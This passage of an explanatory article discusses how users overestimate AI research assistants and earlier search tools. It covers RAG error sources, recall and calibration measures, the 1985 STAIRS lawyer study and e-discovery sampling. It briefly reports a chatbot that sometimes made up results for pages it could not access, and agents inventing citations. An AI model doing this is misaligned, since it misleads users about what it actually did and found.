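# Measuring how far users overestimate the reliability of AI research assistants

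## What it means to overestimate a research assistant

An AI research assistant is a program that takes a question in ordinary language, searches a body of documents and writes an answer that cites some of them. Examples include legal research tools that answer from case law, AI search engines, and the "deep research" modes of general chatbots, which work on a question for some minutes and return a report. People use these programs because reading the documents themselves would take too long, which is also why few can tell how well the program has done. A user overestimates the assistant when they believe its answers are right, or complete, more often than they are. Researchers were already measuring this kind of mistake in the 1980s, among users of keyword search. To measure it, they need figures for both the user's belief and the assistant's accuracy, and some assurance that the two figures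 concern the same thing.

### From question to cited answer

Most of these assistants rest on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a method in which a language model writes its answer from documents fetched for the question. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its name and tested it on Wikipedia, which they cut into 21 million passages of 100 words. One component, the retriever, turned the question and every passage into a list of numbers and ranked the passages by how closely their numbers matched the question's. A language model, the generator, then wrote an answer from the question and the top-ranked passages. With x for the question, z for a passage and y for the answer, the probability of a given answer is roughly

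$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, z)$$

The sum includes only the k highest-ranked passages (five or ten in training), so a passage ranked just below them has no influence on the answer, however decisive its content. The generator can also answer from knowledge it gained in its own training. On one set of questions, the system was right in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer. When a program attaches citations to its sentences, this is one way it can produce a misgrounded answer, meaning a correct statement attached to a source that does not support it.

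Systems in commercial use have more stages, and each can fail. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a typical industrial pipeline that splits documents into chunks, retrieves candidates, reranks them with a second model and passes the best to the generator. When asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, the system gave location, climate and topography. It missed the real reason, which is that the country faces the part of the Pacific where most typhoons form. The passage with that explanation called it only "the country", so the retriever ranked the passage too low. When asked which of two defendants got the longer prison sentence, the system named the one who got four years. The other got eight. The retriever had found the passage recording that sentence, but the reranker scored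 it below its threshold. In another case, the documents had no information on whether a company had raised money in a certain month, and the system answered that it had raised none.

Their pipeline got 27% of the questions wrong on the main English test set. An automatic classifier attributed about two thirds of these errors to chunking, retrieval or reranking, the stages before generation. The classifier agreed with human annotators on the stage in only 57.8% of cases, but the humans placed an even larger share of errors before generation (284 of the 377 they labelled). Outright fabrication was the main fault in about 4% of the errors. These shares are specific to one pipeline. When the researchers changed the chunking and passed more passages to the generator, the errors fell from 832 to 534, and generation accounted for over half of those that remained. Still, many wrong answers begin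 with a document that never reached the generator, and users can't tell from the finished text that it is missing.

Deep-research systems repeat the search many times. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as a loop with three possible actions. The program can search the web for titles, addresses and short snippets; fetch a full page; or stop and write. The failures it lists include relying on snippets without opening the page, stopping before gathering enough evidence, and filling a gap in the report with material that no retrieved source supports.

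Several models often share the work, so that one searches and summarises, another writes notes and an "orchestrator" assembles the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors back through three such systems on 20 research tasks. Components that summarised a single document made mistakes in 1% to 15% of the sentences sampled. In AI-Q, a system from Nvidia, the component that summarised all the results of a query together made mistakes in 62%. Of the errors that reached AI-Q's final reports, 84.7% arose at the orchestrator. About three in ten of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, meaning statements its input did not support, and the rest were faulty citations. An AI judge made these classifications and matched human verdicts on 76% of a sample of 50 sentences, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the broad pattern.

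### Precision, recall and what the screen shows

Two ratios describe how well a search has gone. Let R be the set of documents relevant to the question and A the set that the search returned:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|R \cap A|}{|A|} \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|R \cap A|}{|R|}$$

Precision is the share of the documents found that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant documents that the search finds. (Medical researchers call recall "sensitivity". Hirsch and colleagues use "citation recall" differently, to mean the share of claims that are supported by their citations.) A user can estimate precision without help, by opening the listed documents and counting the relevant ones. Recall also depends on relevant documents that the user has never seen, so to measure it, somebody has to establish independently which relevant documents exist. Baeza-Yates and Ribeiro-Neto's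 *Retrieval Evaluation* describes test collections in which human specialists judge the documents for each test question.

Medical reviews can serve as a substitute because their authors have already searched exhaustively. *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* (Lau and Golder, 2025) put the questions of four such reviews to Elicit, an assistant for scientific literature, in February and March 2025. On the harms of vaping, Elicit returned 38 reviews, of which 16 were eligible. A user could have calculated this 42% precision by checking each review in the list, but could not have learned from the list that Elicit had missed 42 other eligible reviews. Across the four cases, Elicit averaged 39.5% recall and 41.8% precision, while the original human searches averaged 94.5% recall and 7.55% precision. Someone who judged each search only by its list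 of results would therefore rate the far more thorough one much lower. The human searches were not complete either, since Elicit found 11 eligible studies that they had missed.

Newer systems show the same thing. In July 2026 Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, asked three chatbots for the primary studies on 20 medical questions and compared the citations with the studies that Cochrane, a publisher of systematic reviews, had included on the same topics. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the cleanest lists. It cited about four studies per answer and 69% of them were in the Cochrane set, but it found only 17% of that set. GPT-5.5 cited about sixteen, with 65% in the set, and found 63%. Somebody comparing the two lists item by item would hardly notice a difference in quality, though one search had found nearly four times as much as the other. (A cited study outside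 the Cochrane set may still be relevant, so 69% and 65% are probably too low as estimates of what a user would accept.)

Genuine citations and a full-looking list are also weak evidence that an assistant has found most of the relevant papers. Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026), in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, set seven deep-research agents to find the 19 papers behind a table in a 2006 review, with a limit of 20 papers. Five of the seven invented no citations. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.8, returned about 20 papers per run, and on average these included 53.7% of the papers wanted. A user who repeats the question may discover that the first list was incomplete, because responses differ. Liu and colleagues found 39% of the Cochrane studies in an average response and 74% in all the responses pooled. But the user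 still can't tell from comparing two lists how many studies are missing from both.

### Three beliefs a user may hold

"Users trust it too much" can refer to at least three beliefs, and each answers to a different fact.

A user may have a view of how good the system is in general. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, a few of whom expressed their trust as a percentage. One trusted ChatGPT 90 to 95%. Another trusted it 100% where a mistake would not matter and 70 to 80% where the answer had to be correct. The second reply makes sense as an attitude but is a poor estimate of accuracy, since the program is not right more often when less is at stake. Users also have general beliefs about what the system can do. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien,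 Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) examined 11,429 programming conversations from 2023 and 2024 with a chatbot that had no web access, could not run code and kept no memory between sessions. In 450 of them, the user wrote as if it had such abilities, for instance by pasting in a web address and asking for the data there. The chatbot refused outright in only a minority of these cases, and sometimes it made up a result. A user who wrongly thinks the program has just read the page has a false reason to trust its answer.

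A user's belief that a particular answer is right is much easier to test. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a question with a language model's answer and asked for the probability that the answer was correct. Since each answer is either right or wrong, researchers can compare these probabilities with how often the answers are correct.

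Whether a user is right to believe that nothing is missing depends on the answer's recall, or more broadly on whether it covers what the user asked for. This belief can be false even when every sentence of the answer is true. Each task in *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for deep-research agents, has around 20 requirements, and a common failure was a fluent, coherent report on the broad topic that left out names, figures or dates the task required. One task in *AlphaEval* (2026) called for an account of failed AI-agent startups, and no model's report mentioned the distressed sale of Robin AI, a prominent case. For a lawyer, this belief is often the one that matters most, because an accurate summary of five favourable judgments is dangerous if it omits a sixth that went the other way.

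### Belief and reliance

What users say they believe about an assistant is also distinct from whether they accept, check or reject its answers. The literature often blurs the two. Ryser and colleagues, following an older model of trust in machines, define overtrust as *reliance* beyond what the system's reliability warrants, undertrust as too little reliance, and calibrated trust as a match between reliance and performance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) separates them more clearly, defining trust as an attitude towards the system as a whole and reliance as behaviour that can be observed case by case. Over-reliance then means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice.

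Studies that measure both trust and reliance find that they are loosely related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a trust questionnaire correlated at r = .425 with how far they followed the AI's recommendation, which accounts for 18% of the variation in behaviour. People with higher scores also used the underlying evidence less (r = −.29), and one participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". By contrast, the students interviewed in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they had little trust in AI, citing hallucinations and weak mathematics, but relied on it heavily, in part because asking a human expert has social drawbacks. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires on AI use, therefore recommends measuring trust and reliance separately.

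There is a simple reason why behaviour can't stand in for belief. Suppose a user thinks an answer is right with probability p, a mistake would cost them L, and checking costs c. If checking reliably catches the error, it pays when

$$(1-p)\,L > c$$

Suppose two users both believe an answer has a probability p = 0.9 of being correct, and checking it costs 100 dollars. The user who would lose 10,000 dollars if the answer were wrong should check it, and the user who would lose 500 should not. An observer who sees only that one opened the source and the other didn't would wrongly infer that their beliefs about the answer differ.

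### The gap, calibration and discrimination

The overestimation gap is perceived accuracy minus actual accuracy, in percentage points, on the same answers. Over N answers, write c for the probability of being correct that the user assigns to an answer, and y for the verdict, 1 if it is correct and 0 if not:

$$\text{gap} = 100 \times \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\right)$$

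Zero means that the user is right on average, and a negative figure means underestimation. The same subtraction works for completeness, with estimated recall in place of perceived accuracy. In a 1985 test, lawyers thought they had found three quarters of the relevant documents but had found about a fifth, a gap of some 55 points. Steyvers and colleagues use the similar phrase "calibration gap" for a different comparison, between the user's confidence and the model's internal confidence.

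An average can hide a great deal, so Steyvers and colleagues report two further measures. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into M bins by the confidence the user gave them, takes the absolute difference between mean confidence and share correct in each bin, and averages these differences in proportion to the number of answers in the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

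The area under the curve (AUC) measures discrimination, the ability to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. With $N_{+}$ correct answers (confidence $C_i$) and $N_{-}$ wrong ones (confidence $C_j$),

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{N_{+}N_{-}}\sum_{i=1}^{N_{+}}\sum_{j=1}^{N_{-}}\Bigl[\,I(C_i > C_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,I(C_i = C_j)\Bigr]$$

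where I is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The formula in the paper by Steyvers and colleagues leaves out the half-credit for ties, but without it a user who gives every answer the same confidence would score 0, as if they had got every comparison backwards.

Now take ten answers, six correct and four wrong, and three imaginary users.

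| | Confidence given | Mean belief | Gap | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 90% to all ten | 90% | +30 points | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| User B | 60% to all ten | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| User C | 90% to five correct and one wrong; 30% to one correct and three wrong | 66% | +6 points | 0.06 | 0.79 |

User C has six answers in the 90% bin, of which five (83%) are correct, a difference of 6.7 points. The other four are in the 30% bin, where one (25%) is correct, a difference of 5 points. Weighted by each bin's share of the answers (0.6 and 0.4), these differences come to 0.04 and 0.02. The AUC compares each of the six correct answers with each of the four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. The correct answer has higher confidence in 15 pairs, equal confidence in 8 and lower confidence in 1. Ties count as half, so the AUC is (15 + 4)/24.

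User B scores perfectly on the gap and the ECE but knows only the assistant's average accuracy, not which four answers are wrong, so they can check all ten or none. User C, whose gap is slightly worse, can check the four doubtful answers, catch three of the four errors and accept the other six answers with one error among them. The gap can mislead even more badly. A user who gave 40% to each of the six correct answers and 90% to each of the four wrong ones would also average 60%, for a gap of zero, despite trusting every wrong answer more than every correct one. Their ECE would be 0.72 and their AUC 0.

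ECE does not distinguish overestimation from underestimation. Someone who gave all ten answers 30% would have an ECE of 0.30, the same as User A, even though they trusted the answers too little. When both are expressed as proportions, ECE is at least as large as the size of the gap, and the two are equal when every bin errs in the same direction. ECE also needs a fair number of answers in each bin, which is why Steyvers and colleagues calculated it for groups of participants and not for each person.

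AUC depends only on the order of the ratings. If User C raised their 90% ratings to 95% and their 30% ratings to 85%, their AUC would stay at 0.79, but their gap would rise to +31 points, a little above User A's. So a study that reports only AUC can't show overestimation, while one that reports only the gap can't show whether users know where the errors are.

These figures are meaningful only if the belief and the accuracy refer to the same answers. If a chatbot scored 70% on a benchmark, the respondent's "90 to 95%" would be at least 20 points higher, but the respondent was thinking of their own questions, which may be easier than the benchmark's. Putting the same question to the same system again is not enough either, because the answer changes from one run to the next. In the test by Romanov and colleagues, the best agent found between 37% and 74% of the papers across runs of the same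 prompt.

The user and the auditor also have to judge answers by the same standard. A user asked whether an answer is "right" may think only of its conclusion, while an auditor may also fail an answer because its citation doesn't support it. The Stanford audit of commercial legal research tools does this when it counts hallucinations. Suppose two of the six correct answers in the example had citations that didn't support them. By the auditor's standard, only four of the ten answers are correct, so User B, who had no gap before, now overestimates by 20 percentage points, though their belief hasn't changed. A study of overestimation therefore needs to measure belief and accuracy on the same answers and by the same standard.

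## Lawyers searching litigation files, 1985

A 1985 test of keyword search came close to meeting both conditions. In *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, Blair and Maron had two lawyers search the files of their own case until they were satisfied, then estimated how much the searches had missed. The program was IBM's STAIRS, which stored the text of documents and returned every one containing the words a searcher specified. Searchers could combine words with "and", "or" and "not", or require them to appear in the same sentence or paragraph.

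A confidentiality agreement kept Blair and Maron from naming the case. Bauman, who interviewed Blair, identified it in *Text retrieval* (1994) as litigation over the Bay Area Rapid Transit system, whose automatic trains had a troubled start in the 1970s. One failed to stop at the end of the line in Fremont and ran through the station into the car park. The defendant was the engineering company Bechtel, where Blair worked as a document-retrieval specialist.

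The database covered just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages on paper. *Full Text Retrieval* (Blair, 1986) explains that editors had usually picked out the most significant parts of each document, which came to a little over 100,000 pages. The database was therefore not quite "full text", and no query could match a word in the parts the editors had left out.

The two principal defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals, who knew both the case and STAIRS, turned each request into queries and searched until they had a set of documents they thought was adequate. The lawyer then received photocopies and marked each one "vital", "satisfactory", "marginally relevant" or "irrelevant". If the set was not good enough, the lawyer gave the reasons in writing and the paralegals searched again. The lawyers and paralegals could consult each other as often as they liked,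 and most requests took many rounds.

A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that he or she was satisfied. The lawyers had stipulated that they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents to defend the case, so Blair and Maron took this statement to mean that the lawyer believed the search had found more than 75%. They then calculated precision and recall for 40 of the requests and used the other 11 to check their sampling and look for bias in the lawyers' markings.

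### Estimating what the searches missed

Blair and Maron calculated precision directly from the lawyers' markings. For recall, they also had to estimate how many relevant documents no query had found. They could not read 40,000 documents for each request, and an ordinary random sample would have been nearly useless. *STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996), a look back at the study, reports that a typical request had 100 to 200 relevant documents in the whole collection. That is 0.25% to 0.5% of the file, so a random sample of 400 documents would contain one or two. Blair and Maron tried random sampling as a control and found no relevant documents that the lawyers had missed.

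Blair and Maron sampled from parts of the file where missed documents were likely to be. Suppose a lawyer was satisfied with the results of a query for documents containing A and B and C and D. The query would have missed a document with A, B and C but not D, which may well be about the same thing. So Blair and Maron reversed one or more of the conditions, asking for A and B and C and *not* D, then A and B and *not* C and D, and so on. A query with n terms yields 2ⁿ − 2 such subsets, or 14 for four terms. The subsets do not overlap with one another or with the documents already retrieved. Blair and Maron also widened the queries with synonyms they had come across.

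They drew random samples from these subsets and sent them to the lawyer who had made the request. The lawyer marked the documents on the usual scale, without knowing they were samples rather than search results. Multiplying the share marked relevant by the size of the subset gave an estimate of how many relevant documents the subset contained.

Suppose a lawyer has found 30 relevant documents, and a subset of 1,000 unretrieved documents looks promising. The researchers sample 100 of these and the lawyer marks 12 as relevant, which suggests about 120 in the subset. Recall is then about 30 out of 150, or 20%. But there may be other relevant documents outside the subset. Write F for the relevant documents found, M₁ for those missed in the sampled subsets and M₂ for those missed anywhere else:

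$$\text{recall} = \frac{F}{F + M_1 + M_2} \;\le\; \frac{F}{F + M_1}$$

Blair and Maron had no way to estimate M₂, so they left it out, which makes their figure an upper bound. If 50 more relevant documents lay elsewhere in the example, true recall would be 30 out of 200, or 15%. The bound depends on the estimate of M₁, which can be too high for a single request if a sample happens to contain unusually many relevant documents. Over 40 requests, such errors should largely cancel out.

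This design also avoids the problem of different standards, because the same lawyer judged both the found and the missed documents for each request. To check the lawyers' consistency, the researchers sent them some sets again weeks or months later. A few documents dropped a grade, but none changed between relevant and irrelevant. The test took two researchers and six support staff six months and cost almost half a million dollars, which helps explain why so few similar tests followed.

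### One document in five

The searches found 20% of the relevant documents on average, and 79% of the documents they returned were relevant. Recall, the share of relevant documents found, ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%, with a median of about 15% (calculated from the published table). Only one of the 40 searches reached the 75% that the lawyers required, and the next best reached 50%. In nine searches every document returned was relevant, but each of these found less than a fifth of the relevant documents.

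An average over all relevant documents could exaggerate the harm, because a lawyer who has the crucial letter may not need the tenth memo repeating it. Blair's 1986 paper therefore gives separate figures for the more important documents, with 95% confidence intervals for recall:

| Documents counted as relevant | Mean recall | Mean precision |
|---|---|---|
| Vital, satisfactory and marginal | 20.0% (± 4.9) | 79.0% |
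| Vital and satisfactory | 25.3% (± 6.6) | 56.6% |
| Vital only | 48.2% (± 14.8) | 18.2% |

The searches did better on vital documents, but recall was still only 48.2%, and the lawyers had said they needed all of these. That figure may be too high, because Blair left out 13 requests for which neither the searches nor the samples turned up any vital documents. If each of those requests had at least one vital document in the file, recall for vital documents falls to 32.6%.

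The lawyers' belief is harder to determine than their recall, because nobody asked them what percentage they thought they had found. The usual summary, that they thought they had 75% and really had 20%, depends on inferring a number from their statement that they were satisfied. If that inference is right, the gap was at least 55 percentage points, because the lawyers believed they had more than 75% and true recall was at most about 20%.

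The gap was probably large, but the figure of 55 points is less exact than it looks. In his 1996 article, Blair describes the instruction more loosely. The lawyers were to search until they had enough useful documents to conduct the defence, and they volunteered the 75% themselves. They could have had enough for that without finding three quarters of the relevant documents. The parties had also just settled the case, so no trial depended on these searches, and the lawyers were marking hundreds of documents a day on top of their other work. Fatigue may have influenced some of their written statements. But Blair recalls that they always finished a search believing they had at least 75%, and the 1985 paper reports that the results astonished them. The results would have surprised them less if they had stopped only because they were tired of searching.

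A single threshold also can't measure discrimination, which here means whether the lawyers were more confident in the searches that found more of the relevant documents. They said they were satisfied with both the search that found 78.7% of the relevant documents and the one that found 2.8%. They may have been much more confident about the first, but the study didn't record this.

### Why the searches missed so much

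A searcher using STAIRS had to guess the words in a document to find it. For the Fremont accident, the paralegals searched for "accident" together with relevant names. Many of the documents contained neither. People who were angry about the accident tended to call it an accident, while those who might be to blame wrote of an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". Some letters referred only to "the subject of your last letter". The minutes of one meeting began with "We all know why we're here". Other documents discussed the technical causes without mentioning the accident, or were written before it happened.

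The researchers searched for documents about one kind of device, "trap correction". It appeared as the "wire warp" in some documents, the "shunt correction system" in others, the "Roman circle method" in the inventor's papers, and the "air truck" in documents about tests in another city. The researchers gave up after more than 40 hours at the terminal, with no reason to think they had found every name for it.

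STAIRS had a thesaurus to help with this problem. An engineer had spent 18 months compiling it, at a cost of about $150,000. According to Blair, it led to no relevant documents that ordinary searching had not found. The engineer had linked "girders" with "beams", but the lawyers were looking for evidence about "steel quantity", a phrase that engineers did not use. Bauman reports that the documents the lawyers needed on that issue were bills of materials, which simply listed the parts delivered.

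Searchers could not make up for this by using broader queries, because single words often returned far too much. Some matched more than 10,000 documents. The usual response was to add a second required word, then a third, and each addition excluded relevant documents along with irrelevant ones. Blair and Maron illustrated the effect with invented probabilities. Suppose a searcher has a 0.6 chance of thinking of a certain word and a relevant document has a 0.7 chance of containing it. For a second word the chances are 0.5 and 0.6. If all four are independent, the probability that the searcher requires both words and that a given relevant document contains both is

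$$0.6 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.126$$

With the first word alone, it would have been 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. Queries with four or five required words were not uncommon in the test. For five words, with every probability at 0.7, the result is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028. With every probability at 0.5, it is about 0.001, or one relevant document in a thousand.

These numbers only illustrate how fast recall can fall. The assumption of independence is too pessimistic, because words about the same subject tend to occur together. Each search also combined the results of several queries, so it was bound to find more than any single query did. This may partly explain why measured recall was 20% and not 2%.

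The paralegals were not obviously to blame for the low recall. For five requests chosen at random, a lawyer repeated the search at the terminal. These searches had an average recall of 15.2%, compared with 10.7% for the paralegals' searches, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few requests. The searchers also did not improve with practice between the first and second halves of the test. IBM thought well enough of the searchers to bring prospective customers to watch them work.

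### Why the lawyers did not notice

About four out of five of the photocopies the lawyers saw were useful. Perhaps they took the quality of the stack as a sign of its completeness, mistaking precision for recall. If so, they should have been quickest to stop when a set was nearly all relevant. Blair and Maron tested this and found that precision averaged 85.4% in the requests where the lawyer accepted the first set, against 79.0% for all requests, but the difference was not statistically significant.

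Blair added in 1986 that the lawyers had asked for more searching in several cases where the first set already had a precision above 75%, sometimes as high as 100%. They had also said they were satisfied after searches during which precision had dropped sharply. He concluded that their error was more complicated than confusing precision with recall.

The statistical test is weaker evidence for this than his observations are. Blair and Maron compared the requests whose first sets were accepted, and those that needed substantial revision, with the overall average rather than with each other. That average included both groups, which shrinks any difference. The requests that needed substantial revision, about 30% of the total, had an average precision of 62.1%, some 23 points below the accepted ones. Even a direct comparison would not have shown that low precision led to the revisions, because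 further searching tends to bring in more irrelevant documents, so the low precision may have been a result of the revisions. The lawyers evidently did not infer recall directly from the precision of the documents they retrieved, though high precision may still have reassured them.

Surprisingly, the two lawyers and two paralegals overestimated how much they had found even though they had seen every document before, having chosen the documents for the database themselves over the course of a year. Blair recalls that the lawyers sometimes said they remembered more relevant documents than a search had found. They would then continue searching, but still finish believing they had found at least 75%. Blair's explanation is that they remembered the gist of the documents but not the exact words, which they needed for a query, or how many there were, which they needed to judge the result. They reliably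 recognised relevant documents when they saw them, but this did not help with documents the searches had missed.

The lawyers also had little reason to expect poor results. They were not retrieval specialists, and IBM claimed, based on internal studies, that STAIRS could achieve a recall of 80% to 90%. Each search also turned up useful material. In 1960 Don Swanson, an early researcher on text search, had described a "fallacy of abundance", in which people whose library search finds plenty on a subject assume that it has missed little. Blair thought this was exactly what had happened to the lawyers, and later studies found much the same among library users and clinicians.

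### Salton's objections

The study's best-known critic was Gerard Salton, a Cornell computer scientist whose own experiments had favoured automatic text search. In *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems*, Salton (1986) largely accepted the figures but argued that they were typical of working systems, and even rather good.

Salton's main evidence was a 1960s evaluation of Medlars, a medical search service with over 700,000 documents, which human specialists had indexed by subject. Across about 300 queries, its average recall was 58% and its average precision 50%. Narrow queries raised precision to 80% but lowered recall to 19%, almost exactly the STAIRS result. Broad queries raised recall to 89% but lowered precision to 20%. Salton concluded that the STAIRS searchers had ended up at the high-precision end of a familiar trade-off and could have broadened their queries. A broad Medlars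 search returned 500 to 600 documents, which is a lot to read but far fewer than Blair and Maron feared, even though the Medlars collection was much larger than the STAIRS one.

Salton also complained that Blair and Maron had preferred manual indexing to full-text search without testing manual indexing. They had also blamed the size of the file for much of the trouble without comparing large collections with small ones. In a 1970s test on 44,000 NASA documents, searches of titles and abstracts achieved 78% recall and 63% precision, while manual indexing achieved 56% and 74%. That collection was slightly larger than the one in the STAIRS test, so size alone could hardly explain the lawyers' results.

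*Full-text information retrieval* (Blair and Maron, 1990) is a point-by-point reply that had circulated among researchers for several years before it was published. Blair also addressed two of the main points in his own articles. In 1986 he disputed the comparison with Medlars, which assumes that both studies measured recall equally well. He cited Swanson's argument that the Medlars evaluation and the well-known Cranfield tests in England had used biased methods for estimating recall. Swanson thought that the Cranfield researchers might have missed about 90% of the relevant documents. An evaluation that overlooks relevant documents the search missed will report a recall that is too high, so the Medlars searches may have been worse than they appear on Salton's curve.

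Salton was right about manual indexing. Blair acknowledged in 1996 that he and Maron had not compared it with full-text search, and said only that he doubted manual indexing would have done much worse than 20%. That is a much weaker claim than the 1985 paper's conclusion, adapted from a Samuel Johnson quip, that full-text search "is never done well".

Salton's article is about whether other methods would have found more. It does not discuss what the lawyers believed, so it does not dispute that they were mistaken. If he was right that 20% recall is normal for searches with such high precision, other people who search this way and expect to have found most of the relevant documents are probably making the same mistake.

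### Blair's second look

Ten years later, Blair was if anything more pessimistic about the 20% figure. He called it a "best case" for STAIRS because the searchers were skilled and knew the files, and because the estimate was an upper bound. He also cited later support from Daniel Dabney's work and from unpublished tests at the legal database Westlaw. Dabney had found similarly poor results in searches of court decisions, where the language is more uniform than in engineers' letters.

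An article Blair wrote with Bauman is less categorical. It says that 20% is not an inherent limit of text search and that poor organisation of the files would have hampered any method. The complaint against Bechtel had raised 13 issues, and the company had collected documents for each one but merged them into one database with no field for the issue. If it had kept them apart, a search about the accident could have covered a much smaller file, with broader queries. The searchers were unusually well prepared but the database was poorly organised, so "best case" seems too strong a description. The 20% figure comes from one collection and one program. AI research assistants do not depend on exact words in the same way, so their recall has to be measured separately.

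The method of measurement has held up better. Blair contrasted it with "relative recall", in which researchers run several kinds of search, pool the relevant documents and count how many of the pool each search found. Relative recall tends to be too high because the pool leaves out any document that every search missed. He also noted that evaluators have an incentive not to look hard for missed documents, since the less effort they put in, the better the system appears to be.

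### From experiment to courtroom routine

In American civil lawsuits, each side must hand over documents relevant to the other side's requests. When the documents are electronic, this is called e-discovery. The side that holds the files searches them, so its opponent has to trust its claim that the search was thorough. Oard and Webber (2013) explain in *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* that courts and parties used to let lawyers judge whether a search was thorough, and they cite the STAIRS study as a reason not to rely on that judgment alone. In *Victor Stanley v. Creative Pipe*, a federal magistrate judge called sampling the "only prudent way" to test a keyword search.

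The usual method is simpler than the one Blair and Maron used. The searching side draws a random sample from everything it does not plan to hand over, known as the null set, and lawyers read the sample. The share of relevant documents in the null set is called elusion. If the null set has U documents and the search found F relevant ones, then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{F}{F + \text{elusion} \times U}$$

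A search can have low elusion and still miss most of the relevant documents. If a request in the STAIRS file had 150 relevant documents and the lawyers found 30, recall would be 20%. The other 120 would be scattered among nearly 40,000 unretrieved documents, so elusion would be only 0.3%. Oard and Webber also warn that when relevant documents are rare, a search can find none of them and still have low elusion.

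Recall depends on how many relevant documents a search found as well as how many it missed. In *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, a 2023 patent case, the two sides were in a bitter dispute over emails. According to the law firm Sidley, a court-appointed special master worked with them on an order that required an elusion test, which samples the documents a search left out (the null set). According to the decision on FindLaw, the null set had 590,706 documents, and a sample of 2,397 contained two more that Deal Genius should have handed over. That implies about 490 missed documents, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60 to 1,800. Missing 490 would mean a recall of 95% if the search had found 10,000 relevant documents, but 29% if it had found 200.

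Samples of about 2,400 documents are common because 2,399 are enough to estimate any share to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. But that margin is wide when the share is less than one per cent. Some parties agree on a target for recall instead. In *Global Aerospace v. Landow Aviation* the target was 75%, the same figure that the STAIRS lawyers had chosen.

The sample also has to come from the right documents. In many current systems, a program learns from the reviewers' decisions and chooses which documents they see next. When the reviewers stop, some documents remain unread, and lawyers sometimes use "null set" to mean only these. ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, warns that sampling only the unread documents can give a misleading estimate of recall. Such a sample would miss any relevant documents that reviewers read but wrongly rejected. The order in the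 fan case avoided this problem because its null set included the documents that reviewers had rejected.

The amount of review required is still the main obstacle to measuring recall. Dimm estimates in *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing* that lawyers must review about 400/ρ documents for a conventional estimate of recall, where ρ is the share of the collection that is relevant. If 10% is relevant, they must review 4,000 documents. At the 0.25% to 0.5% of a typical STAIRS request, they would need 80,000 to 160,000, at least twice as many as the whole file contained. Blair and Maron got around this by sampling only the promising subsets, which gave them an upper bound on recall instead of an estimate.

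All of these checks require access to the documents that the search did not retrieve. A company searching its own files has that access, but a lawyer using an online research service ordinarily sees only what the service returns and so cannot sample the rest.

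## Library users and clinicians who were satisfied with poor searches

People who search a library catalogue or a medical database are in much the same position as that lawyer. In 1973 the information scientist William Cooper argued that users' own judgment was the best measure of a search system, since only they know what the search was for. Dagobert Soergel replied in 1976 that users may be satisfied with results well short of what was available, especially if asked as the results arrive. Later studies mostly support Soergel, but researchers measured users' beliefs in such different ways that it is hard to tell how much users overestimated their results.

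### Satisfaction with library catalogues

In 1993 Rachel Applegate used the term "false positives" for users who are satisfied with an inferior result. She distinguished material satisfaction, which depends on the quality of what a search finds, from emotional satisfaction, which also depends on the setting and on what the user expected of the task. A user who enjoys searching but leaves with the wrong books has emotional satisfaction without material satisfaction.

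In 1994 Lancaster and colleagues compared professional librarians with university faculty and graduate students, all searching a database on CD-ROM. The faculty and students found only about a third of the really important items, and many said they were satisfied even when their results were very poor. The lawyers who used STAIRS had done somewhat worse, but they made the same kind of mistake.

Researchers disagreed about what does affect satisfaction. In a large 1988 study of database searches, Saracevic and Kantor found that satisfaction rose with precision but not with recall. Su found in 1996 that users gave low ratings when their searches failed to retrieve relevant references, which would make sense if they already knew of some that should have appeared.

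In an experiment published in 2001, Charles Hildreth tried to explain false positives. Sixty-four undergraduates at the University of Oklahoma searched the University of Tulsa's catalogue for up to about an hour. Half used an older version with typed commands and menus, and half used a point-and-click web version with the same records and indexes. Within each half, 16 students had easy tasks and 16 had hard ones. They wrote down the call numbers of the books they chose, and Hildreth's team gave two points for a relevant book and one for a possibly relevant book. The students then answered a questionnaire about how satisfied they were with their results and how easy the catalogue was to use.

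| Catalogue and tasks | Search score (out of 100) | Satisfaction with results (out of 20) | Ease of use (out of 28) |
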